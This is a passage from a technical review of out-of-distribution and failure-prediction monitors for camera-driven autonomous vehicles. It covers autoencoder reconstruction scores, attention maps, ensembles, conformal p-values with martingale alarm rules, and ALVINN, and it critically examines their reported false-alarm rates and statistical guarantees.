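L = Σᵢ wᵢ · d(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ)

Here d is the difference between image xᵢ and its reconstruction x̂ᵢ, and wᵢ is larger for images that the network had reconstructed badly, so an image with an error of 0.06 counts three times as much as one with 0.02. The group's previous method instead duplicated the images that caused false alarms and discarded some of the others.

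With the original two-number code, weighted retraining cut the average number of false-alarm frames per circuit from 156 to 60 when the researchers selected those frames by distance from the centre. With a 16-number code and the full VAE loss, the average fell from 149 to 3. With the longer code in rain, the share of failures predicted three seconds ahead rose from 73% to 91%, and the share of alarms that were correct from 70% to 90%. Stocco and Tonella conclude that two numbers were too few to represent the differences between normal images.

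The drop in false alarms depends partly on the threshold, which they kept at its value from before retraining. If they had reset it to the 95th percentile, about 5% of the errors on normal images would again exceed it. The new threshold would also be lower, so better reconstruction would lead to more predicted failures rather than fewer false alarms. They tested only rain, so the gain may be smaller in other conditions.

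Retraining can also make the monitor less safe. If the car happens to drive well through a scene that the controller does not reliably handle, the program may add that scene to the normal images, making the monitor less likely to warn about similar scenes. Stocco and Tonella did not see this in their experiments, but they list it as an open problem. Their distance measure also requires a map of the ideal path, which the simulator supplies but a robot would not have in a new building.

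### Failures on a familiar road

A car can also fail in familiar surroundings. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) created such failures with deliberately faulty controllers. A program introduced faults into versions of DAVE-2, for example by training them with wrong labels or a poor learning rate, and these versions then drove the usual circuit in sunshine. The weather could not explain their failures, because the scenery matched the autoencoder's training images and only the controller had changed.

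The researchers collected 20 one-lap runs with faulty controllers. They added 21 laps in the extreme weather of the SelfOracle experiment and 30 laps in rain, fog or snow of ten strengths, without the darker skies. Together, the runs contained 349 failures, about two thirds of them from the faulty controllers.

Using the highest reconstruction error in each window, SelfOracle predicted 97% of failures caused by faulty controllers one second ahead and 54% three seconds ahead. With the average error, as in the original SelfOracle, it predicted 59% and 3%. In one example, a car drove straight on at a right-hand bend, and the error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road. Until then, the camera had shown an ordinary road. The high score at one second probably came from cars that were already drifting towards the edge, which gave the camera an unusual view.

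ThirdEye, the new monitor, uses attention maps, which serve the same purpose as the saliency maps in the Yale tests. It adds random noise to an image 20 times and averages the resulting maps to remove small fluctuations. The researchers tried three ways to turn the maps into a score: the average brightness of the map, its change since the previous frame, and a VAE's error in reconstructing it. The third is close to the Yale method, but the researchers tested it against failures of a moving car.

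The VAE that reconstructed attention maps predicted every failure of the faulty controllers three seconds ahead, while the VAE that reconstructed photographs predicted 54%. Both use reconstruction error as their score, so the difference comes from what they reconstruct. An attention map depends on the controller, so it can look abnormal even on a familiar road.

ThirdEye's advantage in extreme weather is less certain. The researchers compared monitors by F3 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of failures predicted) and gives recall more weight. They reported an average F3 of 33 for SelfOracle and 80 for the best version of ThirdEye. But by their own formula, SelfOracle's average precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of about 68. Judging by recall alone, which was 87% for SelfOracle and 100% for ThirdEye, the difference seems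 real but much smaller.

### A comparison with ensembles

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares SelfOracle and ThirdEye, on the same three kinds of failure, with monitors that measure disagreement among predicted steering angles. One of these monitors used dropout, and the others used ensembles of 2 to 120 separately trained networks. The table gives recall three seconds before a failure, with precision in brackets.

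| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty controller in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 89% (70%) | 62% (33%) | 41% (56%) |
| ThirdEye | 93% (19%) | 62% (10%) | 91% (41%) |
| Dropout, 32 samples | 96% (23%) | 63% (21%) | 88% (60%) |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% (43%) | 70% (72%) | 81% (100%) |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% (100%) | 70% (72%) | 81% (94%) |

SelfOracle's recall falls from left to right as the images become more like the training images, as one would expect from a score that measures change in the image. In extreme weather it still had a higher F3 score than ThirdEye and dropout because it raised far fewer false alarms. Averaged over the three kinds of failure and three warning times, F3 was 75 for SelfOracle, 66 for ThirdEye, 76 for dropout and 94 for the ensemble of 50 networks.

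These scores depend heavily on how the researchers counted alarms. ThirdEye scored well above SelfOracle in the 2022 paper but below it in the 2024 paper. The earlier comparison used windows of a fixed 15 frames, while Grewal and colleagues based theirs on each recording's actual frame rate. Grewal and colleagues also chose the threshold that worked best for each monitor on the test runs, so all the figures are probably somewhat higher than an engineer would get on a new circuit.

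It is also unclear how much the two later comparisons penalise alarms in harmless weather. Both papers describe counting false positives on sunny laps but measuring precision in abnormal conditions. The 2020 experiment explicitly counted safe driving in bad weather, so it is the better guide to how often reconstruction error would slow a car unnecessarily.

An ensemble seems to measure the controller's reliability more directly than an autoencoder does, though perhaps not in the tests on faulty controllers. Grewal and colleagues trained new, sound networks for the ensembles and appear to have run them on the existing recordings of the faulty cars. If so, the scores measured disagreement among the sound networks rather than the faulty network's own uncertainty. The scores may have risen because the faulty car had moved into positions from which the sound networks disagreed about how to steer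 back. Such a score still depends on the image, but it responds to differences that affect steering.

In this test, the ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and SelfOracle took 12.8, although the usual objection to ensembles is the computation they require. DAVE-2 is a small network, however, and running five copies of a large modern controller would take much more computation. The ensemble also needs correct steering angles for training.

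### Tests on real recordings

All of SelfOracle's results come from one simulator, and nearly all the later ones come from a single controller design. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined a related question with recordings of real driving. Their novelty score measured how improbable a driving network's internal features were, compared with those from its training data. Their work is not a replication because they did not use an autoencoder.

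One of the networks that Advani and colleagues tested, LaneSegNet, draws a map of the lanes around a car. They counted a frame as a failure if the drawn lanes that were matched to real ones were misplaced by more than half a metre on average. A novelty score based on features from all the cameras had an AUC of 0.636, where guessing gives 0.5. Focusing on the part of the images containing the road raised the AUC to 0.679. A monitor that used only the drawn lanes, and was trained on examples of good and bad maps, reached 0.825.

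The gap between 0.636 and SelfOracle's 0.924 may come partly from the different networks and definitions of failure. The test conditions probably also contributed. Stocco and colleagues made the weather worse until cars crashed, so the most unfamiliar images were also the most dangerous. In ordinary recordings, the network handles many unusual scenes well and makes many errors in scenes that look normal.

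*EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from simulated drives, each labelled by whether a collision followed, and outputs a collision risk between 0 and 1. The monitor can therefore learn to ignore harmless weather from examples of it. However, it needs recorded collisions and may be unreliable for behaviour that is rare in those recordings. To address this, *EvoEye* uses the current monitor to decide which new simulations to collect.

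## The Vanderbilt monitor and its control of false alarms

SelfOracle's threshold depended on a fitted Gamma curve. Cai and Koutsoukos, at Vanderbilt University, avoided assuming a curve by ranking each new reconstruction error against the errors from a calibration set. Their 2020 monitor combines several such ranks for each frame and adds up the evidence over time. In simulated emergency braking, it detected every case of unfamiliarly heavy rain, on average in less than a second, with almost no false alarms. The method's mathematical guarantee is much weaker, because it applies to a single rank and not to the final alarm.

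The monitor is meant for cyber-physical systems, such as cars and drones, in which software reads sensors and controls physical machinery. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos uses "assurance monitoring" to mean measuring, as the system runs, how far each input differs from the training data.

### Ranking one error among many

The underlying method is inductive conformal anomaly detection. Once the VAE is trained, engineers give every image in the held-out calibration set a nonconformity score, a number that is larger for stranger images. Cai and Koutsoukos used the squared reconstruction error. The robot stores only the sorted scores, not the images. For a new image x with score s(x), it computes a p-value:

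p(x) = (number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / n

Here n is the number of calibration images. If 51 of 2,040 calibration images have a reconstruction error at least as large as the new image's, the p-value is 0.025. A small p-value means that few of these familiar images were as hard to reconstruct as the new one.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. About 1% of familiar images then get a p-value below 1%, whatever the distribution of errors. The exact condition is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the n + 1 images is equally likely. Images drawn independently from one source satisfy it.

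*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) adds one to both the count and n, so that the ranking includes the new image. A familiar image then has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value below 1%. The correction matters for small calibration sets. With 127 calibration images, the Vanderbilt formula gives a p-value below 1% at two of the 128 possible ranks, or 1.6% of the time, while the corrected formula does so at one rank, or 0.8% of the time. The correction also prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which would make the result of the next step infinite.

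### Why single frames are not enough

Like a 99th-percentile threshold, a trigger that fires whenever the p-value falls below 1% raises a false alarm about every ten seconds at ten frames a second. Cai and Koutsoukos rejected single p-values for this reason.

A stricter threshold needs more calibration images. To get one false alarm an hour at ten frames a second, the threshold would have to be 1 in 36,000, and the corrected p-value can't get that small without about 36,000 calibration images. With 2,040 images, the strictest trigger that can still fire requires an error larger than that of every calibration image. It would fire on about one familiar frame in 2,041, or about once every three and a half minutes, and it would miss unfamiliar frames whose errors were only moderately large.

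### Betting on small p-values

The VAE monitor therefore computes N p-values for each frame, one for each of N reconstructions from different draws of the code. It then combines them with a martingale, which Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, explain as a gambling game. A player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each p-value without ever risking bankruptcy. After a p-value of p, the capital is multiplied by

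f(p) = b · p^(b−1)

where b is a number between 0 and 1. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair and the player should not expect to get richer. With b = 0.5, the multiplier is 1/(2√p). A p-value below 0.25 then increases the capital, and a larger one reduces it.

The capital after N bets is the power martingale:

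M = f(p₁) · f(p₂) · … · f(p_N)

With b = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, so ten of them raise it from 1 to 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71, so ten of them reduce it from 1 to about 0.03.

No single b is best for every sequence, so Cai and Koutsoukos used the simple mixture martingale, which averages over all values of b:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ b · pₖ^(b−1) db

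For ten p-values of 0.01 this gives about 184 million, and for ten of 0.5 about 0.2.

In a fair game, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C (Ville's inequality). Fedorova and colleagues suggest 20 and 100 as convenient thresholds, for error probabilities of 5% and 1%. They tried the mixture martingale on 9,298 handwritten digits from postal codes. When they shuffled the digits, it ended at about 0.01. In the original order, with the training digits before the test digits, it reached 20 billion, which is strong evidence that the digits did not all come from one unchanging source.

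### The alarm rule

The Vanderbilt monitor calculates a new M for every frame and tracks a running score, a procedure known as the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_t − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold τ. The score uses the logarithm of M because M can become enormous. Subtracting δ in every frame gradually lowers the score when the input is familiar.

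One setting in the braking experiment was N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If all ten p-values were 0.01 in every frame, log M would be 19 (with natural logarithms) and the score would rise by 13 per frame. The alarm would come after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds at 20 frames a second. If only one frame had p-values of 0.01 and the following frames had p-values of 0.5, the score would be back at zero two frames later.

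### Emergency braking in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos ran the braking experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car drove at 90 to 100 km/h towards a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. One network used the camera image to estimate the distance to the stopped car, and another used that distance and the moving car's speed to choose the braking force. The goal was to stop between one and three metres short of the stopped car.

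CARLA sets the amount of rain on a scale from 0 to 100. Rain changed only the image, not the car's grip. The distance network and the VAE trained on 8,160 images with rain between 0 and 20, and another 2,040 images formed the calibration set. In the 200 test drives, rain started between 0 and 10 and increased steadily. It stayed below 20 in 108 drives. The other 92 counted as unfamiliar once rain rose above 20.

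In one of the unfamiliar drives, the rain level rose above 20 after two seconds. The error in the distance estimate eventually reached almost 11 metres, compared with an average of 0.56 metres in testing, and the car hit the one in front.

The researchers compared the VAE with deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), which does not reconstruct images. It trains a network φ to map all familiar images close to a single point c, by minimising

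(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

The nonconformity score of a new image is its squared distance from c. Before this training, engineers fix c as the average of the network's initial outputs. They also leave out the constant terms that networks normally add in each layer. Without both measures, the network could learn to map every image to c. Deep SVDD cannot generate variations of a frame, so its N p-values come from the last N frames. It raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold, without keeping a running score.

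The table shows the setting with the fewest false alarms for each N, or the fastest of these if several were equal.

| Detector | N | False alarms (108 drives) | Missed (92 drives) | Average delay | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 frames | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 frames | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 frames | 75.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20.9 frames | 2.2 ms |
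| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 | 0 | 17.8 frames | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 frames | 2.2 ms |

The VAE and Deep SVDD detectors both caught all 92 unfamiliar drives, but Deep SVDD was up to five frames faster and needed far less computation. The VAE monitor takes 75 milliseconds with 20 samples, so it cannot keep up with the camera, which delivered a frame every 50 milliseconds. Cai and Koutsoukos nevertheless describe the run times as much shorter than the time between frames. The VAE's run time grew in proportion to the number of samples, so decoding them in parallel might help.

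A delay of 18.7 frames is 0.93 seconds, in which the car would cover about 25 metres at its initial speed. That is a quarter of the distance to the stopped car, though the moving car may already have been braking. The simulation stopped at each alarm, so the experiment did not test whether a fallback could still have prevented the collision.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it seems. The researchers searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently using the same 200 drives. The familiar drives were also short. If each lasted about seven seconds, like the one they describe in detail, the 108 drives total less than 13 minutes. Zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of about one every four minutes.

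An alarm counted as correct if the rain level had passed 20, whether or not the car would have crashed, and Cai and Koutsoukos do not report how many of the 92 drives would have ended in a collision. The rain level rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, so after the average delay it was about 2 to 9 points above the limit. According to Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, the distance error is still very small when the rain level has just passed 20. The monitor may therefore have raised many of its alarms well before the distance network's error became large, which leaves more time to react but also slows the car in rain it could have handled.

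On a familiar drive, the VAE could not accurately reconstruct a harmless speed-limit sign, so the p-values fell and the score rose until the car had passed it. In the 2022 version of the monitor, the researchers tried to reduce such effects by multiplying the squared error at each pixel by a saliency map. Unlike the Yale group, which had trained its autoencoder on saliency maps, they kept the VAE that reconstructs photographs and changed only the score. This weakened the response to the sign. With N = 10 and the same thresholds, the average delay in detecting rain rose from 18.7 to 23.4 frames, and the researchers found that the later alarms better matched the growth of the distance error.

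### Painted lines on the road

The other 2020 experiment used a network that steers, accelerates and brakes directly from CARLA's camera images. It had learned by imitating 14 hours of human driving. Other researchers had found that two black lines painted on the road could lead this network off course. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their monitors on 506 images of unpainted roads, calibrated them on another 127, and ran 105 right turns with the lines in different positions and at different angles.

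The monitor detected the attack, which added lines to the road, in all 105 episodes, but only 69 of them ended in a crash. In the other 36, about a third, the network still drove without crashing, so the alarms were false. The lines covered little of the image, and a monitor that averages over pixels could easily have missed them. This one may have detected them because the training images showed so few kinds of scene that any new mark on the road stood out.

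The researchers did not report how many false alarms the monitor raised on unpainted roads in this experiment, and a monitor that always raised the alarm would also have scored 105 out of 105. They left open whether one could tell from the images alone which attacks would cause a crash. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a later paper by Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, describes a VAE that also predicts labels or numerical outputs.

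### Real roads and airports

In 2022, Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the monitor on recordings Ford had made with a real car. A network estimated changes in the car's heading from camera images. The training drive was on motorways, overpasses and bridges in cloudy weather, and the unfamiliar drive was on residential streets in sunny weather. The test used 100 episodes of 20 seconds each, half of them unfamiliar. At every reported setting, the VAE monitor raised no false alarms and missed at most one unfamiliar episode. At seven frames a second, its average detection delay was between 1.5 and 2 seconds.

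This is better evidence than a simulation, but the task was easy. The weather and the type of road changed together, and each condition came from a single recorded drive, so the two sets of images probably differed in many other ways too. The network's heading errors were larger in the unfamiliar episode that was plotted, but the researchers did not check whether the alarms occurred on the frames with the largest errors.

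In a harder test, the monitor had to detect an unfamiliar object in familiar surroundings. Koutsoukos describes a version trained on 23,403 airport images of aircraft and ground vehicles, with people as the unfamiliar class. This version fed several VAE reconstructions of each image into a deep SVDD network and achieved an AUC of about 0.85.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for a single p-value limits how often the monitor fires on input that is exchangeable with the calibration set. It holds for any nonconformity score, including a useless one. If a monitor gave each image a random score, about 1% of familiar frames would still get a p-value below 1%, and so would about 1% of frames in which the car was about to hit a wall. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge in the conclusion of their 2020 paper that unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily lead to large errors.

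Even for familiar input, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), an unlucky set can make the results systematically wrong. Suppose an engineer sets the trigger at the largest of 127 calibration errors. The average false-alarm rate is 0.8%, but one set in twenty leads to a rate above 2.3%, and the robot keeps that rate until someone recalibrates it. The paper also constructs more cautious p-values that remain valid for the particular set an engineer has.

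The final alarm in the Vanderbilt monitor has no such guarantee, because it depends on δ and τ, which the researchers found by searching. Martingale theory could supply one, but only if the p-values were independent and uniformly distributed on familiar input. Fedorova and colleagues achieve this by comparing each new example with all the earlier ones. The Vanderbilt monitor compares every frame with the same calibration set, and *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) notes that p-values from a shared set depend on each other. This dependence is small if the set is large. The source of the N p-values is a more serious problem.

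### Ten reconstructions of the same frame

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos argued that the reconstructions of one frame are exchangeable and that their p-values are therefore independent and uniformly distributed. They withdrew this claim in the 2022 paper. The reconstructions are exchangeable with one another, but they all come from one image, while each calibration score comes from a different image.

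The effect can be large if the ten reconstructions of each frame are almost identical, so that all ten p-values are the same. One familiar frame in a hundred has a p-value of 0.01 or less, because some familiar frames must be the hardest to reconstruct. Since that p-value is used ten times, the power martingale with b = 0.5 reaches at least 9.8 million. If the ten p-values were independent, the chance that all of them were this small would be 1 in 10²⁰. The martingale would exceed a threshold of 100, which should limit false alarms to 1% of frames, whenever the repeated p-value was below about 0.1. This would happen on about 10% of familiar frames.

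Real reconstructions differ somewhat, so the true figure lies between these extremes. The results suggest the extra samples add little information. Going from 5 to 20 samples quadrupled the VAE's run time and shortened the average delay by just over one frame. In the 2022 paper, the martingale values of familiar and unfamiliar frames overlapped by about 32%, and the researchers conclude that the martingale alone would raise many false alarms. The running score reduced false alarms to almost zero. The low count therefore came mostly from adding up evidence over time and from the tuned threshold. Engineers could also apply both methods to the plain reconstruction error.

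### Consecutive frames

Deep SVDD computes its p-values from different frames, but neighbouring frames look alike. Cai and Koutsoukos recognised that a martingale running over a whole drive would keep growing even on familiar input, so they used a short window and assumed that frames within it differ mainly by random noise. That assumption makes the frames exchangeable with one another, but they all show the same scene, while the calibration images show many. If the scene is slightly unusual, every frame in the window gets a small p-value.

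One braking result indicates how much this matters. With a window of 20 frames and a threshold of 16 on log M, deep SVDD raised one false alarm in the 108 familiar drives. That threshold corresponds to a martingale value of nearly nine million, which a familiar window would reach with a probability of at most about one in nine million if the p-values were independent. At 20 frames a second, the monitor would then raise such a false alarm at most once in five days on average, but the familiar drives lasted less than 13 minutes in total. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a single alarm is weak evidence and a mismatch between the test drives and the calibration images could also have caused it.

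In 2022, the researchers chose the window length by measuring how the correlation between frames' scores changed with the time between them. In the braking experiment, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, and they used a window of ten. Only the first and last scores in that window are nearly uncorrelated. Getting ten nearly uncorrelated scores would require taking every tenth frame, which would stretch the window to 4.5 seconds of a seven-second braking manoeuvre.

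The calibration set has a related weakness. Because recorded frames are correlated, Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled them before splitting them into training and calibration sets. As a result, most calibration frames in the Ford data have a near-duplicate in the training set, taken a seventh of a second earlier or later. The VAE can therefore reconstruct the calibration frames better than frames from a new drive on a similar road, which will make the new drive seem more unusual than it is. The calibration frames need to be exchangeable with frames from future drives, but shuffling only makes them exchangeable with the training frames.

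### One calibration window from each drive

Kaur and colleagues take only one randomly chosen window of 16 frames from each calibration drive, because separate drives are much closer to being independent than neighbouring frames are. This limits the calibration set to one window per drive. Their CARLA experiment had 13 calibration drives, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/14, or about 7%, and no single p-value could have fallen below a 5% threshold. A p-value of 1% would require 99 drives.

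They therefore compute 20 p-values for each window, each with its own set of 13 calibration windows, and combine them by Fisher's method. If t is the product of N p-values, the combined p-value is

t · Σᵢ (−log t)ⁱ / i!, with i running from 0 to N − 1.

Two p-values of 1/14, for example, combine to 0.032.

Their nonconformity score replaces reconstruction error with a network's error in recognising how a window has been altered. The program randomly chooses the alteration, such as playing the window at double speed, reversing it or shuffling its frames. The network makes more mistakes on unfamiliar windows. The score can also reveal a camera that is stuck on one image. The Vanderbilt VAE monitor performed poorly in that test because the frozen image still showed a familiar road.

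The guarantee has gaps. All 20 p-values come from the same window, so if that window is unusual, they can all be small together, much like the ten reconstructions of one frame. Kaur and colleagues also note that a guarantee for a whole sequence of inputs would need a fresh calibration set for each input. That would be too slow for a robot, so they reuse the same sets and expect the average false-alarm rate to be close to the chosen rate or above it. On recordings of real cars, the average over five random splits of the data matched the chosen rate.

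In *CODiT*, Kaur and colleagues also tested the Vanderbilt VAE monitor on CARLA driving scenes with artificial rain, fog, snow or darkness that gradually became stronger. The VAE monitor had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing, while their new method scored between 0.97 and 1.00. In the braking experiment, however, the VAE monitor had detected rain perfectly. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since the AUC compares individual windows, including those where the rain has only just begun, while the braking experiment allowed a delay and used tuned thresholds. The braking drives were also easier for a VAE to learn because they all showed a car approaching a stopped car. Kaur and colleagues had an interest in their own method and may have spent less effort on tuning the VAE. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that the Vanderbilt figures would hold for more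 varied driving.

### Predicting unsafe motion instead

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) abandons the attempt to detect unfamiliar input. The paper illustrates why with a simulated cart that a small neural network moves to keep a pole upright. The researchers changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many settings, the motion became very improbable given the training data, yet the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed on its track. An alarm for unfamiliar motion would have been false in all of these cases.

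Their monitor predicts the system's path over the next few moments and calculates by how much it will satisfy or violate a safety rule, such as keeping clear of obstacles. It surrounds this prediction with a margin of error and raises an alarm if a violation falls within the margin. To set the margin, they use adaptive conformal prediction, which does not assume exchangeability. After each step, the program checks whether the true value fell outside the margin and adjusts the error rate it aims for:

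δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the desired error rate and is unrelated to the δ in the Vanderbilt alarm rule. The term e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.0095 and widens the margin, while each success raises the target by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every 19 successes, which is the desired 5% error rate.

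This works for any sequence of inputs, including correlated frames and unfamiliar places, but only as a long-run average. After T steps, the actual error rate differs from the desired one by at most (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ)/(Tγ). If δ starts at 5%, the bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and just under one point after 10,000. At ten steps a second, the robot would have to drive for almost 17 minutes before the bound became useful, and it could crash in the first minute.

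The method also needs the true outcome of each prediction. A few seconds after a prediction, a robot can observe where it went, but it never learns whether an image was unfamiliar, so the same adjustment would not correct the Vanderbilt monitor's p-values. In their tests, Lin and colleagues predicted the collisions of a model car with fixed obstacles and of a race car with moving ones. They assumed that the monitor has the exact map, vehicle state and position of every obstacle. A robot that steers by camera usually has to infer these from the same images that may be unfamiliar.

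## Monitors that use the controller's output or the compressed code

Predicting unsafe motion requires information that a robot with only a camera rarely has. Other researchers kept the autoencoder but changed what they measured. Some tied it to the control task so that its error would depend more on what matters for steering or braking. Others scored the latent code instead of the reconstructed image.

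### A steering network that redraws the road

*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) described ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network passed a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels through a small layer of hidden units to 30 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove up to half a mile of road.

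To estimate how reliable the steering was, Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, gave the network 960 more outputs and trained them to reproduce the image. The same hidden units now served both steering and reconstruction, whereas the MIT car had a separate autoencoder. The reconstruction error was

e = 1 − ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the pixels of the image and those of the reconstruction. The error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for unrelated pictures. Unlike the mean squared error, it stays the same if the whole reconstruction is darker or has less contrast. Pomerleau chose it because overall brightness and contrast can vary even when the scene is familiar.

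Pomerleau compared this reconstruction error with the steering error, the difference between the network's curve and a person's, over a quarter mile of road. The road began as a single lane like the one in the training images, then reached a fork and became a two-lane street. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92, so a linear fit to the reconstruction error would account for about 85% of the variation in steering error.

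Much of this agreement could come from the change of road. If both errors jumped at the fork by five times their usual fluctuation, and half the images came from each side, the correlation would be 0.86 even if the fluctuations were unrelated. Pomerleau described the two curves as nearly identical, which suggests a closer link, but one short drive with one large change is weak evidence for it.

A score that didn't use reconstruction did almost as well. On a clear road, the 30 steering outputs form a single smooth hill around the chosen direction, and at a fork they may form two. Pomerleau measured how far the outputs were from the nearest ideal hill, and this distance had a 0.90 correlation with the same network's steering error.

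In an earlier version, Pomerleau trained the network only to steer and rebuilt the image by running the first layer of weights backwards:

rᵢ = f(Σₕ wᵢₕ oₕ)

Here rᵢ is the rebuilt value of pixel i, oₕ is the activity of hidden unit h, wᵢₕ is the weight between them, and f is the function that limits each unit's output. The correlation between this reconstruction's error and the steering error was only 0.76, even though the reconstruction contains just what the hidden units keep for steering. A network that learns only to steer can give the same code to two different roads that need the same steering angle, and the reconstruction is then a blend of both. The reconstruction error also rose on a left bend sharper than most in the training set, although the network steered correctly there.

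Training the network to reconstruct its input removed the blending but weakened the score's connection to steering. Pomerleau showed this with a network trained on two artificial roads that both required driving straight. Two of its hidden units learned to tell the roads apart, and their weights to the steering outputs were close to zero. Part of the reconstruction therefore depended on units with almost no effect on steering. Pomerleau acknowledged that the score could underestimate the network's reliability when unfamiliar features were irrelevant to steering, but did not test harmless changes.

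The van used the error in three ways. It drove faster when the reconstruction was accurate. When a rough map showed an intersection ahead and the error then rose sharply, the van updated its position on the map. It also ran networks trained for different roads side by side and followed the one with the lowest error, which requires no threshold. Choosing networks this way, the van drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles an hour.

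### A VAE shaped by the predicted distance

Cai and colleagues built the controller's output into a VAE and tested it on simulated emergency braking, the same task as in the earlier Vanderbilt experiment. One part of their model estimates the distance c to the car ahead. The researchers trained this part first and then fixed its weights. They trained the rest to maximise

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c))]

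An ordinary VAE pulls the codes of all images towards the same reference distribution p(z). Here the reference distribution p(z|c) depends on the estimated distance, so images of a car 10 metres away get codes in a different region from images of a car 40 metres away.

Cai and colleagues also distinguished four ways data can differ from the training set, and simulated 50 drives for each of three of them. The plain score in the table is the squared reconstruction error. The weighted score multiplies the pixel differences by a saliency map, as in the other Vanderbilt monitor of 2022. Each score is then converted to p-values, which are combined into a running score, as in the earlier monitor.

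| Type | What changes | Braking test | Missed, plain score | Missed, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The images, but not the correct answer for each image | Rain of 30 to 100, after training with 0 to 20 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Label shift | How often each answer occurs | Distances of 15 to 45 m, left out of training | 11 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Label concept shift | What the image looks like for a given answer | A car ahead of twice the normal size | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
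| Concept shift | The correct answer for a given image | None | – | – |

A monitor that uses only the image cannot detect concept shift. For example, a heavily loaded car has to brake earlier than an empty one, although the view through the windscreen is the same.

The missing distances were the hardest case for the plain score, probably because the road and sky looked normal and only the size of the car ahead was new. Weighting the pixels puts more emphasis on the car, which would explain why the misses fell from 11 to 2. However, on 50 familiar drives in the other two tests, the weighted score raised three false alarms and the plain score raised none. The researchers did not report false alarms for the model they retrained without the middle distances, so the improvement may have come with more false alarms than the table suggests.

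The predicted distance influences the alarm less than you would expect from the design, because during a drive the program reconstructs the image from the encoder's code without checking whether that code fits the predicted distance. Cai and colleagues added such a check for classifiers by measuring how far the code was from the average training code of the predicted class.

An ordinary VAE had an AUC of 0.723 on handwritten digits, with six digits familiar and four unfamiliar. The new model's AUC was 0.878 with the reconstruction error and 0.870 with the distance between codes. The two scores differed more in a test on a classifier that identifies gearbox faults from vibrations. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5% under a heavier load than in training, but the reconstruction error had an AUC of only 0.581 for detecting the new load, compared with 0.698 for the distance between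 codes.

None of the braking tests involved a harmless change. The unfamiliar rain started at 30, well above the training limit of 20, so the tests left out rain just above that limit, which the car might have handled. Cai and colleagues counted every changed drive as unfamiliar and did not report how many would have ended in a collision. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the monitor processed ten samples per frame within the 50 milliseconds between frames.

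### Scoring the code instead of the picture

A monitor can score the encoder's latent code without running the decoder. Scoring the code can catch unfamiliar images that the autoencoder reconstructs well, such as (5, 5) in the earlier two-pixel example.

With a VAE, the usual score is the KL divergence between the image's distribution of codes and the standard normal distribution, summed over the code numbers. Suppose one code number represents rain and has a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Light rain gives it a mean of 1 and a divergence of 0.8, while heavy rain gives it a mean of 4 and a divergence of 8.3. This code number therefore adds about ten times as much to the score in heavy rain, however accurately the decoder reconstructs the drops.

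This divergence measures how far a code is from the bell curve, not how far it is from the training codes. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which are also the values for a code number that carries no information about the image. An unfamiliar image that activates none of the encoder's learned features could therefore get the lowest possible score.

The score also can't respond to a detail that the code leaves out. If a traffic cone doesn't change the code, the image gets the same score as an empty road. Reconstruction error would still be high at the cone's pixels.

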